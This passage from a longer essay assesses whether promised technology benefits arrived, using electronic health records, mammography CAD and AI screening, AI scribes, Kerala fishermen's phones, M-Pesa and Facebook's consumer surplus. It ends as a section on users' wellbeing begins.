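Agha reports that HITECH's payments were projected to total $30 billion over nine years, but that the CBO put the net cost at $19 billion because it expected electronic records to reduce medical spending. By that estimate, the federal government would save a little over $1 billion a year. RAND had estimated that Medicare alone would save about $23 billion a year once adoption was complete.

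### The 2013 reassessment

RAND's original schedule implied savings of about $59 billion a year by 2013. That January, RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013) reported that the promised savings had not come. Yearly health spending had meanwhile grown by $800 billion, but this increase proves little, because spending would have grown without computers too, and RAND had forecast savings relative to that growth.

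Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, checked each of the 2005 assumptions. Only 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals were using even a basic system. Manufacturers had not designed their systems to exchange data, so records tied patients to one health system instead of being available wherever they sought care. Doctors found the software hard to use, and many vendors had built it mainly for documentation and billing. Fee-for-service payment still dominated, and few providers had reorganised their work.

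Their explanation for the shortfall largely matched the CBO's warnings from five years earlier, but they still defended the forecast. They blamed the design and use of the technology rather than their colleagues' analysis, and expected the predicted benefits to follow once the conditions were in place. Under this reasoning, almost no evidence could count against the forecast. The 2005 study had already attributed null results to bad implementation, and the 2013 review attributed the national result to the same cause.

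A forecaster can estimate how likely a forecast's conditions are to be met. RAND projected $81 billion in savings if four conditions were met: wide adoption, systems that exchange data, effective use and changes in how health care works. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The conditions probably make each other more likely, which would raise the figure.

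### What happened to hospital costs

*The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality of medical care* (Agha, 2014) tested whether electronic records, or software that advises on treatment, saved hospitals money. It compared hospitals that adopted the technology at different times. The data covered 2.5 million admissions at about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005, all of patients insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

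Billed charges rose by 1.3% after adoption, with no sign of savings even five years later. The p-value of 5.6% implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to a rise of 2.6%. The $81 billion in savings that RAND projected was about 4% of national health spending at the time, and a fall of that size is well outside the interval. Charges are not the same as costs, however, and a hospital with better records may simply bill for more of what it does. The thesis version of the study also found no significant change in the length of hospital stays, and shorter stays accounted for over 40% of RAND's projected savings.

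Some hospitals may save money even when the average hospital does not. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) examined operating costs at thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009. Costs rose at first after adoption. In places with a strong information technology sector, they fell below their starting level after three years, while hospitals elsewhere still had higher costs after six. The hospitals that saved followed something like the productivity J-curve, in which a firm's results dip while it reorganises and then improve. One likely reason for their savings is that they could more easily hire people who knew how to install the systems and rebuild work around them.

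Savings on particular tasks are easier to find. *Value of the Electronic Medical Record for Hospital Care*, a review of 23 studies, describes one hospital where monthly transcription costs fell by 75% and laboratory tests by 18%. But RAND forecast that savings on transcription in doctors' offices would be only $1.7 billion a year. Of the 16 studies in the review that examined economic effects, nine found a gain and seven found none.

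### Deaths and drug errors

In that review, all 18 studies that looked at quality of care reported an improvement, though four gave no details. This unanimity is suspicious because Agha's much larger study found little effect on deaths, readmissions or harmful drug reactions. In the thesis version, the death rate fell by 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 points to a rise of 0.30.

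The most favourable national evidence comes from Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (2018). They compared the number of functions in each hospital's system with the share of older patients who died within 30 days. The data covered 15 common conditions at 3,249 hospitals between 2008 and 2013, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018).

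Each function that a hospital had at the start of the study was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year as the function matured, which would offset the initial increase after about 15 months. Each function added during the study was associated with a further fall of 0.21 points a year.

These effects are too large to take at face value. If they are additive, a hospital that began with five functions would have reduced its death rate by 1.7 points after five years, several times the largest reduction compatible with Agha's data. The software had improved since Agha's period, which may explain some of the gap. But hospitals chose when to add functions, and those adding them may also have been improving care in other ways. The gains came mainly from smaller and non-teaching hospitals, where the researchers thought installing the system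 might have prompted wider efforts to improve quality.

Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021) surveyed the wider literature in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* and concluded that the technology improves care and lowers costs, but that the effects have been modest, slow and very uneven. Their conclusion about quality is fair, but the two large hospital studies support the claim of lower costs only for hospitals in favorable locations.

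### Desk work and AI note-taking

RAND's estimate of the systems' cost to doctors included a 15% loss of productivity for three months but no lasting increase in paperwork. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time and improve physician well-being*, the organization's chief AI officer, Paul Lukac, says that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients. Electronic records did not create all of that work, since doctors also wrote notes on paper, but the ratio shows that the systems are far from freeing doctors' time.

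AI scribes are meant to remove part of this burden. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check. In an early study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study followed 263 clinicians at six health systems. Like the early evaluations of school laptops, it was weakened by the lack of a comparison group.

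*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. One group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the third group, and DAX made no significant difference. For a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes, a 9.5% reduction saves about 11 minutes a day.

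Doctors in both scribe groups nevertheless found their work less demanding. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found only two randomized trials of scribes among 13 studies. Its combined estimate is that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.10 SD decrease to a 0.61 SD increase. Burnout fell on average, though the results do not rule out a lack of benefit in a new setting.

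A larger, nonrandomized study from 2026 compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved was too small to fully explain the lower burnout seen in earlier research. Doctors may value looking at the patient instead of the screen, or they may report feeling better because they have a new tool. A trial without a dummy version of the tool cannot rule out the second explanation.

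RheumNow reports that scribe users also saw about half a patient more per week. That improves access, but under fee-for-service payment it also means more bills. *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that an earlier comparison at Atrium Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, found no significant financial difference between users and non-users. None of these studies shows that patients became healthier or that their care became cheaper.

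### Verdicts and lags

The lags are measured from about 2011, when a quarter of hospitals had a basic electronic record. RAND's forecast about drug reactions has to be judged separately, because about nine-tenths of the 2.2 million reactions it hoped electronic records would prevent each year were outside hospitals, where neither Agha nor Lin and colleagues looked.

| | Lower spending | Fewer harmful drug reactions | Better hospital care |
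|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | $81 billion a year by 2018 (2005) | 2.2 million fewer a year (2005) | Higher quality, with no size or date (2009) |
| Speed of adoption | 9% of hospitals in 2008, 98% in 2018 | 40% of doctors by about 2013 | 9% of hospitals in 2008, 98% in 2018 |
| Benefit lag | None, because no national saving of this size came | Unknown | About 2 years, if the fall in deaths is real |
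| Evidence lag | About 3 years | No adequate result yet | About 7 years |
| Verdict | Did not arrive | Cannot be told | Arrived late or smaller |

The evidence on spending came quickly because Agha could study hospitals that had adopted the systems long before the subsidies. Those hospitals used older software, so large savings from later systems would have weakened the verdict, but the 2021 survey found only modest savings. For an individual hospital, *arrived only under certain conditions* is more accurate, because Dranove and colleagues found lower costs in places with a strong technology sector.

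## Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Federal payments also helped to spread computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. American radiologists adopted it widely before any study was large enough to show whether it helped them find cancer. Software based on modern AI has since been tested in a large randomized trial in Sweden, so forecasters can compare two generations of technology in much the same job.

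### What the maker claimed

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA 1998) announced its approval of R2 Technology's ImageChecker. The radiologist first read the mammogram film in the usual way and then switched on the software, which highlighted areas that might be cancer. The radiologist looked at those areas again and decided whether the woman needed more tests.

The sensitivity of screening is the share of women with cancer whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A radiologist who recalls more women for further tests will usually find more cancers but also raise more false alarms, so higher sensitivity alone is weak evidence that screening has improved.

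The FDA's announcement gave figures only for sensitivity, the share of cancers detected. The software raised it from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88, according to the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA estimated that, of the 20 cancers radiologists missed, half had visible signs they had overlooked and half looked benign. If the software helped only with overlooked signs, it would have had to detect almost eight of those ten cancers to achieve the reported gain.

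Much of the early evidence on computer-aided detection came from old films. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists re-examined 377 mammograms that had been read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the woman's cancer diagnosis. In 177 cases, the radiologists picked out the exact place where the cancer later appeared. Researchers can run software on such films and count the missed cancers it marks, but estimating a gain in sensitivity from that count assumes that a busy radiologist would act on the correct marks.

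### Payment and adoption

Few clinics bought the software at first. Congress required Medicare to cover it in late 2000, with an extra payment of $15 per mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The payment had risen to $19.13 by 2003.

Health Imaging's *AIM* describes a study of Congress's decision to have Medicare cover computer-aided detection (CAD), led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. Manufacturers had lobbied for coverage, and members of Congress may have feared seeming to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress had closed its own office for assessing technology in 1995. The share of Medicare screening mammograms that radiologists read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found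 that it reached 74% in 2008.

### What happened in clinics

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the clinics started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after.

| Seven clinics that adopted CAD | Before | After |
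|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in recalls, biopsies and specificity were statistically significant, but those in sensitivity and cancers found were not. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led clinics to recall about 157 women, and perform biopsies on 15 of them, for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to a milk duct and usually less dangerous than invasive cancer.

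This study is good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed cancers. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, which includes the 88% the FDA had reported. The study calculated that a firm answer would take about 750,000 mammograms.

Fenton's group published a larger study in 2011, covering 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. NEJM Clinician reports that 1,013 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Sensitivity did not change, and with that many cases, chance would move the estimate by only about 2.5 percentage points either way. The harm was smaller than in 2007, with recalls rising from 8.4% to 8.9%.

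*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) answered two possible objections to these studies, that they included old film mammograms and that they included radiologists who were new to the software. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD from 2003 to 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

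After adjustment for the women's age and other characteristics, the data were compatible with a gain in sensitivity of at most about one percentage point, whereas the FDA had reported a gain of eight. The study was not randomized, and clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult cases. But that bias would have to be large to hide an eight-point gain, and the two groups of women were similar in age, breast density and family history.

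Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. By their figures, Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year, 80% of them for screening, and radiologists used CAD to read 83% of the screening mammograms. That makes about 26 million payments a year. Medicare paid roughly $7 for each use, and private insurers often paid over $20.

### Why the laboratory gains disappeared

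The early tests of computer-aided detection (CAD) used a far higher share of cancer cases than radiologists see in a clinic. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including those of 31 women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screening. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

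In that test set, the radiologists raised about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer they found. If the same changes in rates occurred among 1,000 ordinary women, five of whom had cancer, the radiologists would find half an extra cancer on average and raise about 70 extra false alarms, or 140 per extra cancer. This is only a rough illustration, because people read test films differently from real ones, but it is close to the 157 recalls per cancer that Fenton and colleagues estimated.

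Radiologists could avoid those false alarms only by dismissing almost every mark. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each cancer radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists who have learned that nearly all the marks are wrong can easily dismiss a correct one.

Relying on the software may also have led radiologists to miss cancers in the parts of the image it left unmarked, but this has not been established. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions when CAD had not marked them. Among the 107 radiologists in their own study who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Another large reading study found that the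 marks had no influence on radiologists.

Insurance payments help explain why clinics kept using CAD despite its lack of benefit. Insurers paid for its use on each mammogram, whether or not it helped the radiologist. A clinic that stopped using it would have lost that income and might have worried about being blamed for a missed cancer. Use continued to grow for years after the 2007 study.

### The Swedish trial

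The newer software learns to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms. Researchers at Lund University tested one such system, Transpara, in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

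Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas, as CAD had done.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with 44% fewer readings to do and no significant rise in false alarms. The estimated increase in detection had grown as more data came in. An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation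 or erosion?*.

The reduction in reading follows almost directly from the rule for assigning radiologists. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, the average mammogram needs 1.1 readings instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The researchers could not know in advance whether they could remove so many second readings without missing more cancers. American clinics would not save work this way, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

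The older software had also been compared with double reading in a randomized trial of 31,057 women in Britain. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) found that one radiologist with CAD detected about as many cancers as two without it. But American clinics were choosing between one radiologist with CAD and one without, which the trial did not compare. MASAI has a similar limitation, because it tested the software and the new reading rule together and can't separate their effects.

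### Cancers between screenings

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. These are often aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them.

In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (82 cases against 93), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly did so, but they did not show that it was lower.

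Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The improvement in sensitivity is significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. If interval cancers had matched the control group's 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

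With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared over the next two years. Without AI, the other 1.2 would have come to light at a later screening, or later still, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but some small cancers grow too slowly to do harm. The next screening round will provide better evidence, because if AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity* that later rounds and cost-effectiveness still need study.

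Better software may not solve the problem of interval cancers. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, a newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

A much larger trial, EDITH, has now begun in Britain. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that the National Health Service was recruiting for it and will invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial will cost £10 million and run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With more than six times as many women as MASAI, it could detect a much smaller change in interval cancers if the researchers follow the women for long enough.

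### Verdicts and lags

We measure the lags for CAD from 2003, when radiologists used it on just over a quarter of Medicare screening mammograms. We judge the newer software's effects on workload and interval cancers separately, because the MASAI trial tested the effect on workload much more conclusively.

| | CAD in the United States | AI: less reading, no loss of safety | AI: fewer interval cancers |
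|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Almost 88 of 100 cancers found instead of 80 (1998) | Interval cancers no more than 20% higher, with fewer readings (trial begun 2021) | Fewer missed cancers (2026) |
| Speed of adoption | 4.8% of Medicare screening in 2001, 74% in 2008 | Many Swedish regions had begun by 2026 | Many Swedish regions had begun by 2026 |
| Benefit lag | None, because no gain came | None; readings fell from the first use | Unknown |
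| Evidence lag | About 8 years | None; the trial began before wide use | No adequate result yet |
| Verdict | Did not arrive | Arrived as promised, in the trial | Cannot be told |

MASAI took less than five years from its first participant to its results on interval cancers. The 2011 study of CAD came 13 years after approval, partly because researchers had to wait for clinics to adopt the software before they could collect enough cases. If American researchers had started a trial of MASAI's size in 1998 and finished it as quickly, they would have had a good chance of detecting the promised eight-point gain, and would have published their results in 2003, before most clinics had bought the software.

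A forecaster in 2015 who judged the next generation of software by CAD's record would have wrongly expected no gain in detection. That record was still a good reason to doubt the next vendor's laboratory results. Once a randomized trial had tested the new software in ordinary screening, a forecaster should have relied mainly on the trial.

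## Mobile phones and mobile money

Most of the promised benefits described so far came late, reached only some adopters or never came. Mobile phones in poor countries are a test of whether large benefits can arrive quickly. In Kerala, a state in south-west India, fishermen began carrying phones in 1997, and fish prices changed within weeks. Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, spread to almost every household in under ten years, and two economists credit it with lifting about 2% of households out of extreme poverty. The evidence is much stronger for the change in fish prices than for the fall in poverty.

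### Fish prices in Kerala

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) describes a morning in January 1997, just before phones arrived. Eleven fishermen at Badagara beach found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two other beaches within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without any fish, and the price was almost 10 rupees (about 28 US cents) a kilogram. The average boat at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees in profit, although fuel for the trip to the next market would have cost only about 205 rupees. But fishermen at sea could not find out the price at other beaches. Most markets were open for only three hours, so a boat could visit just one a day, and storing the fish cost too much.

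Mobile service reached three areas of the coast at different times. The phone companies started with the largest city and weren't planning for fishermen, but the signal carried 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, where most of the boats worked. Jensen had begun a weekly survey of 300 fishing units at 15 beaches in September 1996, so he could compare areas that had just received service with areas still without it. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest price among the five markets in each area, in rupees per kilogram.

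| Area and start of service | Before any service | From January 1997 | From July 1998 | From May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhikode, January 1997 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Kannur, July 1998 | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Kasaragod, May 2000 | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

In each area the gap collapsed when local service began and changed little when service began elsewhere. Any other cause would have had to reach the three areas on the same dates as phone service. Neither the average catch nor its variation along the coast changed, so steadier catches can't be the reason. Before phones, every boat sold at its home beach. Afterwards, 30 to 40% sold somewhere else on a typical day, often after calling several buyers from the sea. The share of boats that failed to sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero.

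Incomes changed much less than prices did. Profits rose by about 9%, or 133 rupees a day, after the cost of the phone and extra fuel. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day. Boats without them also gained, by 97 rupees a day, because on days of large catches the boats with phones took their fish elsewhere and left more buyers for the rest. A handset cost about 5,000 rupees and paid for itself in less than two months.

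Shoppers paid just under 4% less for sardines, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7% to a negligible rise. Jensen valued the gain to consumers at 0.14 rupees per person per day, or about 0.6% of what the average person spent.

### How far the Kerala result generalises

Niger's grain markets open only once a week. Traders and farmers used to travel long distances just to learn prices, according to Proparco, a French development finance institution. *Information from markets near and far* (Aker, 2010) estimated that the arrival of mobile phones between 2001 and 2006 reduced price differences between grain markets by 10 to 16%. The effect was stronger where transport between markets cost more.

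In Kerala, variation in fish prices fell by more than half, even after Jensen accounted for changes in areas without phone service. A forecaster who applied that figure to Niger would have predicted an effect several times too large. Jensen had expected the biggest gains for goods that spoil. A grain trader who finds low prices at a market can store the grain and wait for a better price, whereas a fisherman has to sell the same morning.

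Kerala's fishing industry also had unusual advantages, because it had in effect made much of its complementary investment before mobile phones arrived. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) conducted 80 interviews in 2012 with people throughout the trade, on the same coast and further south. They accept Jensen's finding on prices but explain what made it possible. Middlemen had once lent money to boat owners and then set the price they paid for the catch. From the 1980s, fishermen's cooperatives offered loans and hired auctioneers to get the best price. Without that change, many fishermen would have known about a better price down the coast but been unable to sell at it.

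Owners of large boats had more use for price information than owners of small ones. The owners of a boat with a crew of 45 to 50 might owe money to investors at several beaches. Each investor could auction the catch at their own beach, and the owners phoned them to compare prices. A boat with a crew of four or five caught too little to justify a longer trip. One owner of such boats had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year. Srinivasan and Burrell also found some lenders who required borrowers to sell to them and some buyers who colluded to lower prices, although the fishermen Jensen interviewed had reported neither. The market may have changed in the more than ten years between the two studies. Srinivasan and Burrell warn that many text-message price services in other countries rely on the assumption that people can act on a price as soon as they know it.

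### How M-Pesa works

M-Pesa began with a British government project in 2000 to improve access to financial services. The government gave the phone company Vodafone £1 million to develop a product for East Africa. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere write in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* that the original plan was to offer small loans, but it soon became clear that most customers wanted to send money to each other.

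The mobile money service M-Pesa opened in Kenya in March 2007. A worker in Nairobi who wants to send money to his mother gives cash to an agent, who adds the same amount to the worker's mobile money account. The worker then sends the money by text message, and his mother collects cash from an agent near her village. By 2014 Kenya had 110,000 of these agents but only about 2,600 cash machines.

M-Pesa's first customers were better off than most Kenyans, and critics soon suggested that it was leaving the poor behind. Jack and Suri (2012) replied that poor people had joined more slowly but were increasingly using it, and Demombynes, of the World Bank, found that it had spread quickly to the poor. Jack and Suri's early research showed that when families fell ill or lost income, those with access to M-Pesa received more money, sooner and from more people.

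### The estimate of 194,000 households

In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack examined whether M-Pesa had also reduced poverty. By then 96% of Kenyan households had at least one mobile-money user, so there were hardly any non-users left to compare with users. Instead, they compared households by how many mobile-money agents had opened within a kilometre of their home between 2008 and 2010. They left out later growth because agents may by then have been choosing locations where demand was high. The sample shrank from 3,000 households in 2008 to 1,608 in 2014, partly because the researchers had dropped Nairobi.

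Each additional agent reduced the share of households in extreme poverty (less than $1.25 per person per day) by 0.7 percentage points. Suri and Jack multiplied this effect by the average increase in agents and the number of households in the country to estimate that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 85,000 to 300,000.

The gains were largest in households headed by women. Among these households, extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower where six agents had opened nearby than where none had. Suri and Jack also estimated that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation. Suri told MIT News that a woman who used to grow vegetables might now sell them at a market or open a food kiosk. The move out of farming is statistically significant, but the move into business is no longer significant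 once Suri and Jack correct for having tested several outcomes.

### The criticism

Bateman and colleagues criticized the estimate in 2019. Some of their objections are weak. They wrote that the study had no control group, but 55% of the households had no new agents nearby and served as the comparison. They pointed out that almost half of small Kenyan businesses close within a year. But the study measured consumption in 2014, at least four years after the new agents opened, so the average already includes most people whose businesses had failed. They also objected that much of M-Pesa's profit goes to foreign shareholders. That matters for Kenya's economy, but it doesn't affect whether the surveyed households became less poor.

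Bateman and colleagues' point about displacement is more serious. If a woman opens a kiosk and takes customers from a neighbour's kiosk, her gain is partly the neighbour's loss. Suri and Jack compared households within the same small area, so if the neighbour had fewer agents nearby, that loss would make M-Pesa's effect look larger. Bateman and colleagues also note that the study counted savings but not debts, although M-Pesa had made it easy to borrow by phone. Households can consume more for a while by borrowing.

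The most important objection is that agents may have opened where people were already richer. Suri and Jack's figures partly support this. Among households headed by women, those with six new agents nearby consumed 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those with none. But their consumption had grown by only 8.5% more since 2008, so they must already have consumed about 10% more in 2008. Across all households, consumption grew no faster near new agents, and all of the 2014 advantage already existed in 2008. The poverty estimate uses only the 2014 levels, so some of the effect attributed to M-Pesa may come from this earlier advantage.

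M-Pesa could have caused part of the early gap, because the 2008 survey took place more than a year after the launch. Suri and Jack also checked a separate 2007 survey of rural households and found that food consumption did not predict where agents would later open. The best-supported conclusion is that M-Pesa helped households headed by women, while the figure of 194,000 is much less certain.

The history of microcredit, or small loans to poor people, is another reason for caution. An influential 1998 study in Bangladesh reported large benefits for women who borrowed, but later researchers largely discredited it, according to Bateman and colleagues. Suri and Jack themselves cite a series of randomized trials that found very limited economic effects from microcredit. They argue that poor women may gain more from a cheap way to manage the money they already have than from extra capital. CGAP's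 *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* likewise attributes M-PESA's gains to easy payments instead of loans or insurance. This explanation is plausible, but the trials tested loans, so they can't confirm it. A forecaster who had only the 2016 study should have expected the true effect to be smaller than the estimate.

### Why the benefits came quickly

Fishermen and M-Pesa customers chose the technology and paid for it themselves. A fisherman who gained nothing could stop paying for his phone within weeks, whereas schools in Peru kept the laptops their government had sent. Customers' choices also improved M-Pesa, which its designers had planned to use for offering loans. Jensen thinks this may explain why information kiosks set up by governments and charities had often done worse than phones. However, voluntary purchase doesn't guarantee quick gains. Factory owners also chose and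 paid for electric motors, and they still waited years for most of the benefits.

Phones also removed one obstacle in each case. Fishermen had boats, buyers and fuel but didn't know the prices, and Kenyan families were already willing to help each other but had no cheap way to send cash. The same technology achieves little where the obstacle doesn't exist. Two large phone companies closed their mobile money services in South Africa, partly because many people there already had bank accounts.

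To benefit from mobile phones, fishermen only had to make a few calls and steer for a different beach. They caught fish exactly as before. Hospitals, by contrast, had to reorganise before electronic records could save them money.

The benefit in Kerala was also easy to measure, because a narrower price gap is an improvement in the market itself and a weekly survey can record it. Poverty depends on many things besides mobile money, and Suri and Jack needed six years of surveys to estimate M-Pesa's effect on it.

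### Verdicts and lags

The lags for Kerala are measured from 1997, when phones reached the first stretch of coast. Those for M-Pesa are measured from its launch in 2007, which makes them slightly too long. Nobody had promised the fishermen any benefits, so Kerala's score in the first column is for a prediction from economic theory.

| | Fish prices in Kerala | M-Pesa: access to financial services | M-Pesa: less poverty |
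|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Similar prices in nearby markets once sellers can compare them (theory, no size or date) | Better access in East Africa (2000) | Higher living standards for people without banks, with no size or date |
| Speed of adoption | 60 to 75% of boats by 2001 | 96% of households within ten years | 96% of households within ten years |
| Benefit lag | A few weeks | None; use began at launch | At most 7 years |
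| Evidence lag | About 10 years | None; use is easy to count | About 9 years |
| Verdict | Arrived as promised | Arrived as promised | Arrived only under certain conditions |

The condition in the last column is that a woman headed the household. The verdict would change to *cannot be told* if the early advantage of households near agents explains the rest of the gain.

In Kerala, the benefit of mobile phones appeared years before the evidence for it was published. By the middle of 1998, Jensen had 18 months of prices from beaches with and without service, enough to show the effect, but the paper came out in 2007. The lack of a published result in the first few years of a rollout is therefore only weak evidence that the benefit hasn't come.

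## Social media and the measurement of benefit to users

Fishermen in Kerala and M-Pesa's customers paid for what they used, which is some evidence that they valued it. People also chose to use social media, but most platforms are free. Economists have therefore paid people to stop using a platform to find out how much money they would require. Other researchers have measured how people feel with and without it. The two methods give conflicting results for Facebook. Users want substantial sums to stop using it, but those who stop report feeling slightly better.

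### Paying people to give up a service

Consumer surplus is the value users place on a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30 of surplus (example from Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*). If a good is free, its whole value to the user is surplus.

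Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered each American Facebook user in their study a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to give up the service for a month. The researchers promised to carry out the choice of one person in every 200, so a careless answer could cost someone money.

Suppose five people use a free service, and the lowest sums they would accept to go without it for a month are $0, $5, $20, $75 and $400. Researchers can't observe these sums directly, but by offering many similar people different amounts to give it up, they can learn what share would keep the service at each amount.

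| Size of offer | Share who keep the service | Contribution to average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 80% | $4 |
| $5 to $20 | 60% | $9 |
| $20 to $75 | 40% | $22 |
| $75 to $400 | 20% | $65 |

Each contribution is the width of the price range multiplied by the share who refuse. The contributions add up to $100, which is also the average of the five sums. The average is well above the median of $20 because one user accounts for four-fifths of the total. If the researchers had offered no more than $200, they would have estimated the average at $60.

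The median Facebook user wanted $48.49 to give up the site for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance. A much larger survey in 2022, of 53,083 users in 13 countries, found a similar median of about $31, or $49 in the United States (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). Several of that survey's researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

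That survey also shows that people may not know how much money they would want in return for leaving. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 users who had agreed to leave for the sum offered. Only 170 accepted, and 113 stayed away for the full month. Some probably never saw the email, but others may have found that they wanted more money than they had thought.

### How people felt after leaving

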